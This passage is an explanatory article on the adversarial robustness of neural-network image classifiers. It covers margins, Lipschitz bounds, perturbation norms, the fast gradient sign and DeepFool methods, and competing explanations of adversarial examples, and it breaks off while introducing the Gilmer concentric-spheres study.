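# Why small input changes can produce large output changes, and how robustness is measured

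## What counts as a small input change, a large output change and robustness

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a trained system keeps behaving correctly when its input changes in a way that should not matter. Researchers study it mostly in neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to example data instead of rules that a programmer wrote. A network can do well on ordinary test data and still go wrong on an input that looks, to a person, just like one it got right. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green when a single pixel is turned green, though the paper grants that the example is arguably artificial. Test accuracy does not reveal such failures, because it averages over a dataset. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau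 and colleagues, 2021), a white paper written largely by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, concludes that average accuracy cannot settle whether a system is safe or reliable.

To say that a small change in the input caused a large change in the output, researchers must choose how to measure each change, because the network does not define either measure.

### A network as a function

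A neural network takes a list of numbers and returns another list. For an image classifier, the input is the colour values of the pixels and the output is one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. The numbers pass through layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives nearly the smallest possible example, a network that computes max(0, 2x + 1) from one number x.

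A toy network with one input can show the main quantities. It takes the average brightness x of a photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1, and returns a score for "day" and a score for "night". Suppose that people would call anything brighter than 0.5 a day picture, and that the network's day score minus its night score equals 2(x − 0.5). The network's answer then switches at 0.5, which matches people's judgment. That point is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier's answer changes from one class to another. For a classifier that takes every pixel of an image as input, the boundary is a surface in a space of thousands of dimensions.

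At x = 0.8 the day score leads by 0.6. This lead is the margin, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines as the top score minus the runner-up's. Some authors, including Petersen and Zech (2025) in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, also use "margin" for the distance from an input to the boundary, which is a different quantity. For example, a second toy network with a score gap of 20(x − 0.77) has the same margin of 0.6 at x = 0.8, but its boundary lies at 0.77. A drop in brightness of slightly more than 0.03 changes its answer from day to night, while the first network tolerates a drop of 0.3.

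The two networks differ in slope, and the general name for the relevant slope is the Lipschitz constant: the largest ratio of output change to input change over a stated region. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, writes the condition as

$$\|f(u) - f(v)\| \le K\,\|u - v\| \quad \text{for all } u, v,$$

and the constant is the smallest K that satisfies it. For the score gap of the first toy network K is 2, for the second 20. Dividing margin by constant gives a distance within which the answer cannot change, 0.3 in one case and 0.03 in the other. Petersen and Zech prove the general version for two classes. If the score on the correct side is at least s and the constant is C, then no adversarial example (an input with a small perturbation chosen so that the system errs) lies closer than s/C.

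With many classes and Euclidean distances, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives the guaranteed distance as M/(L√2), where M is the margin and L is the Lipschitz constant. The factor of √2 appears because a perturbation can lower the leading score and raise the runner-up at the same time. If each score moves by M/2, an output change of length M/√2 closes the gap. The same paper points out that a large margin is evidence of robustness only if the constant is known and small. Even with a constant of 1, a network trained without regard to the margin has guarantees that are correct but close to zero.

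Luo shows that the constant of a deep network is at most the product of its layers' constants. If each of ten layers can stretch a difference by at most a factor of 2, the network can stretch it by at most 1,024. This is one way depth could amplify a small change, though there may be no actual input at which all ten layers stretch a difference by the maximum. Petersen and Zech therefore warn that global bounds may be pessimistic. If the first toy network's slope stayed 2 above a brightness of 0.4 but rose to 20 below it, the constant over the full range would be 20. The guarantee at x = 0.8 would shrink to 0.03, although the boundary would not have moved and the nearest failure would still be 0.3 away. A local constant, computed only over a neighbourhood of the input, would restore the guarantee to 0.3, but computing one for a real network may require an impractical amount of computation.

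### How large is a change to an image or a sentence?

A perturbation is a change made to an input that should not change the correct output. To give it a size, researchers use a norm, a rule that turns a whole list of changes into one number. Two norms dominate. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of all changes together:

$$\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}.$$

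The budget, usually written ε, is the largest perturbation that a test allows under the chosen norm.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Computers commonly store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. If a perturbation moves every number by 8/255, or about 0.031, its L∞ size is 8/255 and its L2 length is √3,072 × 8/255, about 1.74. Turning one black pixel white instead gives almost the same L2 length, √3 or about 1.73, but an L∞ size of 1, which is about 32 times larger. An L2 limit of 1.74 allows both changes, while an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows only the first, which is faint and spread over the whole image. The best-known adversarial example, in which a network mistook a panda for a gibbon, used this kind of change.

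An L2 budget set for one image size does not carry over to another, because the same change per pixel adds up to a greater L2 length in a larger image. Albarghouthi uses greyscale digits of 784 pixels and lets each pixel vary by 0.1, which allows a total change with an L2 length of up to 2.8. A robustness figure is of little use without its norm, its budget and the size of the input.

None of these norms measures what a person sees. If a chessboard pattern with one-pixel squares shifts sideways by one pixel, every pixel value changes by the maximum amount, yet the viewer sees the same chessboard. Delseny and colleagues call such measures "choices of the analyst and not intrinsic properties of the world", and list finding an acceptable similarity measure for images among the unsolved problems of certification.

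The need to choose a definition of a small change is more obvious with text. Albarghouthi considers a classifier that decides whether a film review is favourable, and offers two definitions. A small change could be a few spelling mistakes, or it could be swapping words for synonyms, so that a "delightful" film becomes an "enjoyable" one. The first definition is based on the number of edits and the second on whether the meaning stays the same. Inserting "not" is a single edit but reverses the correct answer, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing the correct answer, as when a prompt for a language model is reworded. In his malware example, an attacker adds code that doesn't affect what the program does, and Albarghouthi requires the changed program to have both equivalent behaviour and similar syntax.

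All of these measures depend on a judgement about the right answer. Petersen and Zech make this judgement explicit by comparing the trained classifier with a ground-truth classifier, which represents how a person would label the input and can also return "neither". An altered input counts as an adversarial example if it lies within the stated distance of the original, the ground-truth classifier puts both in the same class (other than "neither"), and the trained classifier is right on the original and wrong on the altered version. Without the condition on the ground truth, a picture of a panda that someone had redrawn as a wombat would count as the network's failure. Petersen and Zech also prove that, for linear classifiers, adversarial examples exist whenever an input lies farther from the person's boundary than from the network's. The second toy network meets this condition at x = 0.8,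 where the person's boundary is 0.3 away and the network's is 0.03 away.

### Changed scores, changed labels and harm

A network's scores can change a lot without changing the label it predicts. If a two-class network's probabilities go from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.55 and 0.45, the label stays the same. A much smaller change, from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, flips the label. Counting only changed labels therefore misses the large shift in the first case, and measuring only the size of score changes makes the flip in the second look trivial.

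Whether a changed label causes harm depends on the task and the rest of the system. Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that reading a red light as green is dangerous if there is no fallback safety measure. Albarghouthi distinguishes robustness from safety, which requires that the system never reach a bad state. For instance, a robot controller must not output "right" when an obstacle stands to the robot's right. If a slight change in a sensor reading moves the output from "left" to "backward", the label has changed but the safety property still holds. A controller that outputs "right" for every reading near that obstacle is stable but unsafe, because it steers the robot into the obstacle.

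Some networks do not output labels. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, where the output is a control action and similar traffic conditions should not produce drastically different actions. For such networks, one has to state how many units of output change are too many.

### Local and global robustness

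Local robustness concerns the neighbourhood of one input. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a network f locally robust at an input x with correct label y if

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max_i f_i(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x'.$$

A classifier is robust at x if every input within the budget gets the correct label. The maximal safe radius is the largest budget for which the answer at x stays the same, and it equals the distance from x to the decision boundary. Any known failure gives an upper bound on that radius, while a proof that no failure exists within some distance gives a lower bound.

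Fukuda and colleagues define local robustness almost identically, except that the label must match the network's own answer at x, whether or not that answer is correct. Under their definition, a network that labels every picture a cat is robust at every input, so this kind of robustness score needs to be reported with the network's accuracy.

Global robustness covers the whole input space. Fukuda and colleagues fix a box of possible inputs and two numbers, ε and δ, and require that if any two inputs in the box differ by at most ε in the L∞ norm, a given output differs by at most δ. Both inputs vary, so a verifier has to analyze two runs of the network at once. If the output has Lipschitz constant K over the box in the same norm, the property holds with δ = Kε.

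Any classifier that assigns more than one label across a continuous range of inputs has a boundary between labels. Inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together, so no such classifier can keep its label unchanged under small changes to every input. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) therefore requires only that when the network is confident about one input, every sufficiently similar input receives the same label.

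Cost is a further obstacle. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), global verifiers do not scale to the network sizes that local ones can handle, and researchers commonly estimate global robustness by checking local robustness at a set of inputs. That helps to compare networks, but it guarantees nothing about the neighbourhoods of inputs outside the set. For images, the full space may be the wrong target anyway, since most combinations of pixels, as Albarghouthi remarks, are meaningless noise whose classification nobody cares about. For a controller that reads a handful of speeds and angles, the full box is a sensible thing to ask about. (Usage varies: Delseny and colleagues stretch "global robustness" to cover changes in a system's design choices and internal parameters as well.)

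### Two senses of brittleness

Brittleness is a large or abrupt loss of correct behaviour after a change that should not matter, and the word covers two different faults. One is sensitivity at inputs that the system normally handles. For example, a network may recognise the object in an ordinary, well-lit photograph, but a faint perturbation makes it misidentify the object. The other is abrupt failure at the edge of the conditions in which the system works. A pedestrian detector might find 98 people in 100 in daylight and at dusk, but only 20 in 100 once the light falls slightly further. This failure can occur without any tampering with the image, even if the detector withstands every small perturbation that a tester tries at noon.

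Delseny and colleagues make nearly the same distinction without using the word. They separate coherency, which means giving equivalent responses to similar inputs, from the ability to perform the intended function with abnormal inputs, such as those from a failed sensor, or in unspecified conditions. They expect the latter to be difficult because a learning algorithm can learn only what is in its data.

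Detecting the second fault requires knowing the edge of the operating region, which is the set of inputs or conditions in which tests or proofs have shown that the system behaves as required. The operating region differs from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the developer declares that the system should work. Delseny and colleagues place the definition of the ODD in the concept of operations, before requirements and architecture. At that stage the ODD can only express an intention, whereas the operating region is established by testing the finished system or proving its properties. If the developer of the pedestrian detector declares "day and night", the ODD includes hours in which the detector fails. A system may also work in conditions that nobody has declared, such as light snow. Formal ODDs define the declared conditions as ranges of parameters, so testers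 can measure how much of the domain they have covered.

### What each kind of metric answers

The second toy network shows why no single measure of robustness suits every purpose. At a brightness of 0.8, with changes of up to 0.04 allowed, the network fails a worst-case test because it classifies 0.76 as night. If the brightness is instead drawn uniformly at random between 0.76 and 0.84, the network is right 87.5% of the time. The worst case is the better guide when an opponent picks the change, and the probability of a correct answer is better when the change comes from noise with a known distribution.

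In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) treat a network that predicts quantities as a black box and compute a measure that, with high probability, indicates an upper bound on its mean squared error for a given amount of noise. A related approach, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe as quantitative verification, computes the proportion of inputs that satisfy a required property. This proportion does not show which inputs to avoid, and finding them requires mapping the input region.

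| Metric family | Question | Typical measures | Second toy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | How near is the nearest failure? | Smallest perturbation that changes the output; share of test inputs classified correctly under every change within a budget; distance within which a proof rules out any change | 0.03 away from x = 0.8 |
| Probability | How probable is failure? | Probability of a correct output when perturbations follow a stated distribution | 12.5% at x = 0.8, with even noise of up to 0.04 |
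| Region | Over what region does the system work? | Operating region; share of the declared domain that tests have reached | Correct below 0.5 and above 0.77, wrong in between |

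## The panda classified as a gibbon: how tiny pixel changes add up

The panda that a network classified as a gibbon comes from a 2014 paper, but researchers had found such images a year earlier. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took trained image classifiers and searched, for a given image, for the nearest image that the classifier would label differently. For an image x of n pixel values between 0 and 1 and a wrong label l, the task is to

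$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^n.$$

Finding an exact solution is generally infeasible for a deep network, so they minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is small here when the network assigns the label l to x + r. The number c controls how heavily the formula penalises large perturbations, and they adjusted it until the network gave the perturbed image the wrong label. The search follows the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel value changes.

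Researchers found tiny pixel changes that made every network they tested misclassify every image they tried. They made AlexNet, the classifier that won the ImageNet photo-recognition contest in 2012, label a random selection of pictures as ostriches, although it had classified the original pictures correctly. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

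Small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, had test errors below 2%. Distortions averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced their accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet the networks still classified half of them correctly. So the size of the perturbation alone can't explain the errors.

The perturbations also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other, then built adversarial examples against one of the first two.

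| Change made to the test images | Error of the other network from the same half | Error of the network from the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, average size about 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations transferred rather weakly to the network trained on none of the same data. This is roughly as expected, because a smallest-possible perturbation only just crosses the first network's boundary, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further on. But enlarged perturbations built for one network made another fail on 43% of images, which should not happen if each network had its own random blind spots.

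### How much eight layers could stretch a difference

To see where a small difference might grow, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each AlexNet layer that has weights. For the five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11. For the three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, they were 3.12, 4 and 4. Multiplying all eight gives about 793,000. (AlexNet's other operations include ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. Neither can increase a distance. Its contrast-normalisation layers can, and the product leaves them out.)

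The network may never stretch a difference by that much, because each layer applies its maximum stretch only to differences in a particular direction. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together leave the size of every difference unchanged.

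Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds guarantee that no adversarial examples exist nearby, but large bounds do not imply that any do. The bounds also do not explain why adversarial examples transfer, as they acknowledged.

### Many small changes in the right direction

The 2013 paper described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. It speculated that they might lie close to virtually every image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a much simpler explanation, arguing that the networks are too linear and that a linear function of many inputs is enough to produce the effect.

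Take a score that is just a weighted sum of the pixel values, wᵀx. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by wᵀη. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the largest increase comes from raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then contributes ε times the magnitude of its weight. With n pixel values and an average magnitude m, the score rises by

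$$w^\top \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

The L∞ size of the perturbation is ε however many pixels there are, but its effect on the score grows with n.

A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values. If all the weights have the same magnitude m, the chosen perturbation shifts the score by 3,072εm. If a coin toss instead decides the direction in which each value moves, the contributions are +εm or −εm with equal probability and mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is √3,072 × εm, or about 55εm. The chosen perturbation is therefore about 55 times as effective as the random one, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of dimensions, although both move every value by the same amount.

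Suppose m is 0.01, ε is 8/255 and the correct class leads by 0.5. The chosen change moves the score by 0.96 and flips the answer. The random change typically moves it by 0.017, so noise would have to move the score almost 29 times as far as it typically does to flip the answer. The chosen change's advantage is smaller when the weights are unequal, and it disappears if one pixel has all the weight.

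A deep network is not a weighted sum, but near a given image its gradient says how to approximate it by one. That gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where J is the loss, θ stands for the network's weights and y is the correct label. Every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The method needs only one gradient calculation, whereas the 2013 search needed a whole optimisation for each image.

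Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda example this way, using the GoogLeNet network. The budget was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record after GoogLeNet rescales the pixel values. The network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the pictures with these figures.

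For a truly linear classifier, the method is exact and finds the most damaging change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, and with ε = 0.25 its error rose from 1.6% to 99%. With the same budget, a maxout network, which is a deep network built from linear pieces, had an error of 89.4% and an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This budget lets each pixel change by a quarter of the brightness range, which is not tiny, but they argue that people can still read the altered digits easily because MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink.

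"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compares training on chosen changes with training on random ones. Training a maxout network on fast gradient sign examples alongside clean ones reduced its error on new examples of that kind from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network was trained instead with random noise that moved each pixel by ±ε, the error was still 86.2%. Random noise has almost no net effect on a weighted sum, so it gives training very little to correct.

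### A distance within which the answer cannot change

For the toy networks, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant gave a distance within which the answer could not change. With more than two classes, each rival class needs its own lead and its own constant. Let a be the class with the top score at x, and for each rival class b write g_b for the score of a minus the score of b. The answer can change only if one of these differences falls to zero. If K_b is the Lipschitz constant of g_b over all inputs within a distance R of x, then for any perturbation r no longer than R,

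$$g_b(x+r) \ge g_b(x) - K_b\|r\|.$$

The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖r‖ is less than g_b(x)/K_b. The answer therefore cannot change while ‖r‖ is smaller than both R and the smallest of these ratios.

Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 8 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 4 for "fox". Within a radius of 0.5, suppose the cat–dog difference has a Lipschitz constant of 12 and the cat–fox difference has one of 40. The two ratios are 3/12 = 0.25 and 4/40 = 0.1, so the guaranteed radius is 0.1, the smaller of the two. "Fox" sets the limit even though "dog" is the runner-up, because the lead over "fox" is only slightly larger and can shrink much faster.

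The guaranteed radius shrinks as the constant grows. With AlexNet's product of 793,000 and a lead of 3, the radius would be about 0.0000027 (after the factor of √2 for a difference of two scores). Changing one colour value of one pixel by a single brightness step is a change of 0.0039, roughly 1,500 times as large, so the proof would cover no change that an image file could record. A local constant can be far smaller, but estimating it from sampled gradients, as the CLEVER score does, does not give a proven bound.

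When the score difference is linear, the bound is exact. The Lipschitz constant is the Euclidean length of the weights, and the distance to the decision boundary is the margin divided by that length. For perturbations measured in the L∞ norm, the divisor is the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the example with 3,072 weights of 0.01 and a margin of 0.5, the distance is 0.5/30.72 ≈ 0.016, or about four brightness steps per pixel.

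### Measuring the distance to the nearest failure

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built a measurement on the exact linear case. They define a classifier's robustness at an image as the minimal perturbation distance, the L2 length of the smallest change that alters the label. To estimate it, their algorithm

1. approximates every score near the current image by a linear function,
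2. uses the exact formula to find the nearest linear boundary,
3. moves the image there, and
4. repeats from the new position until the label changes.

A final overshoot of 2% pushes the image across the boundary. The summary measure for a whole network is the ratio of each perturbation's length to its image's length, averaged over the test images.

The algorithm takes the best-looking step each time and may miss the true minimum, so its result is an upper limit on the distance. Even so, it found much smaller perturbations than the fast gradient sign method did:

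| Network | Images | Test error | DeepFool estimate | Fast gradient sign estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 1% | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.12 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 | 0.047 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation with 0.19% of the image's length was enough on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fast gradient sign method, which works with an L∞ budget while the table measures L2 length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used a single ε per dataset for this method, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images. Still, the last two rows show that a weak attack can get even the ranking of networks wrong.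 GoogLeNet is more robust than CaffeNet by the fast gradient sign estimate but less robust by the DeepFool estimate.

An average distance can also hide a few images with very near failures among many with distant ones. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, replaced it with two numbers. Write ρ(x) for the L∞ distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. For a chosen threshold ε,

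$$\text{frequency} = \Pr[\rho(x) \le \varepsilon], \qquad \text{severity} = \mathbb{E}[\rho(x) \mid \rho(x) \le \varepsilon].$$

Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs with a failure within the threshold, and adversarial severity is the average distance to the failure among those inputs. The term "severity" is confusing because a smaller number means a worse failure. With the paper's threshold of 20 brightness steps, if 80 out of 100 images have a failure 18 steps away, the frequency is 80% and the severity is 18. If only 5 have a failure, but each is 2 steps away, the frequency is 5% and the severity is 2.

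Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important than severity, because a network with a low frequency is robust most of the time. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats that advice. It seems right when the inputs come from ordinary use, but severity matters more when an attacker can choose which image to alter, because the attacker would pick one of the 5.

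Both numbers depend on ρ, which is intractable to compute exactly. Bastani and colleagues restricted the search to the region around each image in which every ReLU stays on or stays off. The network is exactly linear inside that region, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the nearest failure. To save time, they looked only for changes that switched the label to the class with the second-highest score. A nearer failure may lie outside the region.

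Researchers usually tested a defence by generating adversarial examples with one algorithm, training on them, and then measuring the improvement with the same algorithm. Bastani and colleagues did this on MNIST with the 2013 search. The retrained network looked more robust when they measured it with that search, but not when they used their own method, because training had fitted the network to one algorithm's examples. A defence can also make attacks fail by hiding useful gradients, which is known as gradient masking.

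All of these measures need a label that can change. A network that draws an image or predicts a quantity has no decision boundary to measure a distance to. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, divides the change in the output by the change in the input instead:

$$\psi = \frac{|h(x) - h(x+\delta)|}{|\delta|}.$$

Kent calls this the susceptibility ratio. He uses a short gradient search to find the perturbation δ of a given size that changes the output most, then takes the geometric mean of the ratio over many images and sizes to get one figure for the network. The idea comes from chaos theory, in which two nearby starting points drift apart as a system evolves over time. Kent uses the network's layers in place of time.

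On ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on photographs of food, the difference grew about 747-fold between input and output, an average of 44% per layer. Growth did not continue at that rate in deeper networks. In a comparison across depths, the ratio was 781 for ResNet18 and 847 for the 152-layer ResNet152, so more than eight times as many layers increased it by only 8%. Multiplying a typical growth factor per layer therefore doesn't reliably predict how a deeper network will behave.

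The figure of 747 also depends on how Kent measures distance. He uses the root mean square, which adjusts for the number of values, and an image has far more values than the 101 scores his network returns. In ordinary Euclidean length, the same growth would be about 19-fold for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks. The ratio also leaves out the margin, so multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 10 makes the ratio ten times larger without changing any of the classifier's answers.

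### How well the linear account holds up

The linear argument explains why a chosen perturbation has a much larger effect than noise of the same size, and why one gradient calculation is often enough to find it. It also offers an explanation for transfer, in which a perturbation made to fool one network also fools another. If the harm depends mainly on direction, a perturbation only needs to point roughly along the gradient and be large enough. Goodfellow and colleagues gradually increased ε along one direction for an image of a digit and found wrong answers over long, continuous ranges of ε, which suggests that adversarial examples are not confined to tiny, scattered pockets. They argued that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that is harmful for one tends to be harmful for another.

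Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a maxout network's adversarial examples to two simpler classifiers: a softmax classifier, which is linear apart from its last step, and an RBF network, which responds only to inputs near stored points. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF and maxout networks, the figure was 54.3%. The softmax classifier's closer match fits the linear explanation. But an RBF network is about as far from linear as these models get, and its answers still matched far more often than the roughly 11% expected from picking among the nine wrong digits at random. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

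The most direct test of whether networks are linear over such small changes came five years later, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019). A ReLU network consists of linear pieces joined at creases, and the paper gives a method for locating every crease along a straight line between two inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to lines from ordinary images to their fast gradient sign versions. If the network were linear over that distance, each line would stay within one piece, but the lines crossed many. For normally trained networks on one of the two datasets, the adversarial direction had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a random direction.

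Many creases may not matter if the slope barely changes at each one, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way. The gradients differed by over 250% on average. The researchers concluded that their results falsified the core assumption of the linear explanation.

This seems to refute the strict assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece. It is less clear that it refutes the argument about many small changes adding up. The 250% compares whole gradients, but the effect of a perturbation depends only on the part of the gradient that lies along it. The slope in that direction could stay positive all the way from the original image to the adversarial one, even if the rest of the gradient changes completely. The fast gradient sign method does work, which requires at least some of the small effects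 to add up.

Their other result is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are "too linear". Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines, so the more robust networks were also more linear. This makes sense if robustness depends on steepness, since the output of a gently sloping linear function changes little when its input changes slightly.

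High dimension explains only part of the steepness. Suppose that typical images of two classes differ by 0.1 in every pixel, always in the direction of the weights. Their scores then differ by 0.1mn, which grows with n as fast as the effect of the perturbation. An attacker starting from a typical image of one class must move each pixel by 0.05 to reach the midpoint, whether the image has a hundred pixels or a million. For a much smaller change to suffice, the network must also put weight on many pixels, or patterns of pixels, that barely separate the classes. The linear argument does not explain why training produces such weights, and rival explanations of adversarial examples give different reasons.

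## CIFAR-10 classifiers under study: competing explanations of why small changes suffice

A classifier may rely on patterns that barely separate the classes simply because those patterns raise its accuracy. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, largely using experiments on CIFAR-10. Its images are small enough (3,072 numbers each) that researchers can train and attack many networks. Other researchers attribute the effect of small changes to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the way networks pack information into their layers, or the size of the region that a network classifies as "cat".

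### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they take the feature's average agreement with the label, first on ordinary images and then after an adversary has changed each image as harmfully as the budget allows:

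$$\rho=\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,],\qquad \gamma=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

A useful but non-robust feature has a positive ρ and a negative γ, so it helps classify ordinary images but points to the wrong class under attack.

Suppose a classifier sees two independent measurements of each image. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both follow bell curves, the second alone classifies more accurately than the first alone (97.7% against 84.1%), because its class averages are further apart relative to its spread. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance (1 for the first and 40 for the second) and is right 98.7% of the time. But an adversary with an L2 budget of 0.2 can cut that to 9%, almost entirely by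 changing the second measurement. With the same budget, the adversary would reduce the accuracy of a classifier that used only the first measurement from 84.1% to 78.8%.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse bell-shaped classes of this kind in general and find that training on worst-case perturbations has much the same effect as adding variance in every direction. In the example, this would reduce the weight given to the second measurement and lose some accuracy on ordinary data.

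To test whether real images contain such features, they relabelled CIFAR-10. They slightly perturbed each training image, say of a dog, until a normally trained network classified it as a chosen target class, say cat, and then labelled the altered image "cat". To a person, the new dataset looks almost entirely mislabelled. They trained a second network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled images. If the perturbations were quirks of the first network, the second should do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on ten classes.

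| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.)

In the last row, all images of one class received the same new label. For example, every dog might be labeled a cat. The visible content of the pictures then predicts the new label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would get nearly every ordinary test image wrong. The network still got 43.7% right. Using a fixed rule to relabel the images also helps answer an objection by Gabriel Goh, who found that when the new labels are random, robust features leak a small amount of information about them. Under the fixed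 rule, robust features point mostly to the wrong class.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features a robust network uses. A classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy even under attack.

Their account also predicts that an attack on one network should fool another that relies on the same fragile patterns. The researchers trained five architectures on the relabelled images, with perturbations made using a ResNet-50 network. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images.

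Some adversarial examples do not rely on useful non-robust features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a second network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist, but claim that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable, even if they are not the only cause.

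A more damaging objection concerns the companion experiment. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether non-robust features are really useful. According to *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural network classifiers* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the 2023 paper also found that networks trained on the "robust" images are still highly fragile under stronger attacks. If so, cleaning the data does not remove the vulnerability, and some of it must come from the network.

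Gao and colleagues propose a possible explanation. For example, suppose a linear network is trained on 3,072 random points in 3,072 dimensions, each in its own class, to output 1 for a point's own class and 0 for all the others. The score for one class must be zero at the 3,071 other points, so it can depend only on the direction at right angles to all of them. A typical point has a length of about 55 but extends only about 1 in that direction, so a change of roughly that size is enough to alter the answer. A classifier that simply chose the nearest stored point would withstand any change up to about 39. The network relies only on a fragile pattern that is a small part of the large difference between the points. The proof concerns random data and a network that fits it exactly, so it shows that this can happen but not that it does happen with photographs.

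### Errors that are rare but never far away

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied how a network can be wrong so rarely and yet have an error close to almost every input. They built a dataset in which they could measure both the error rate and the distance to the nearest error. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to classify points by sphere.

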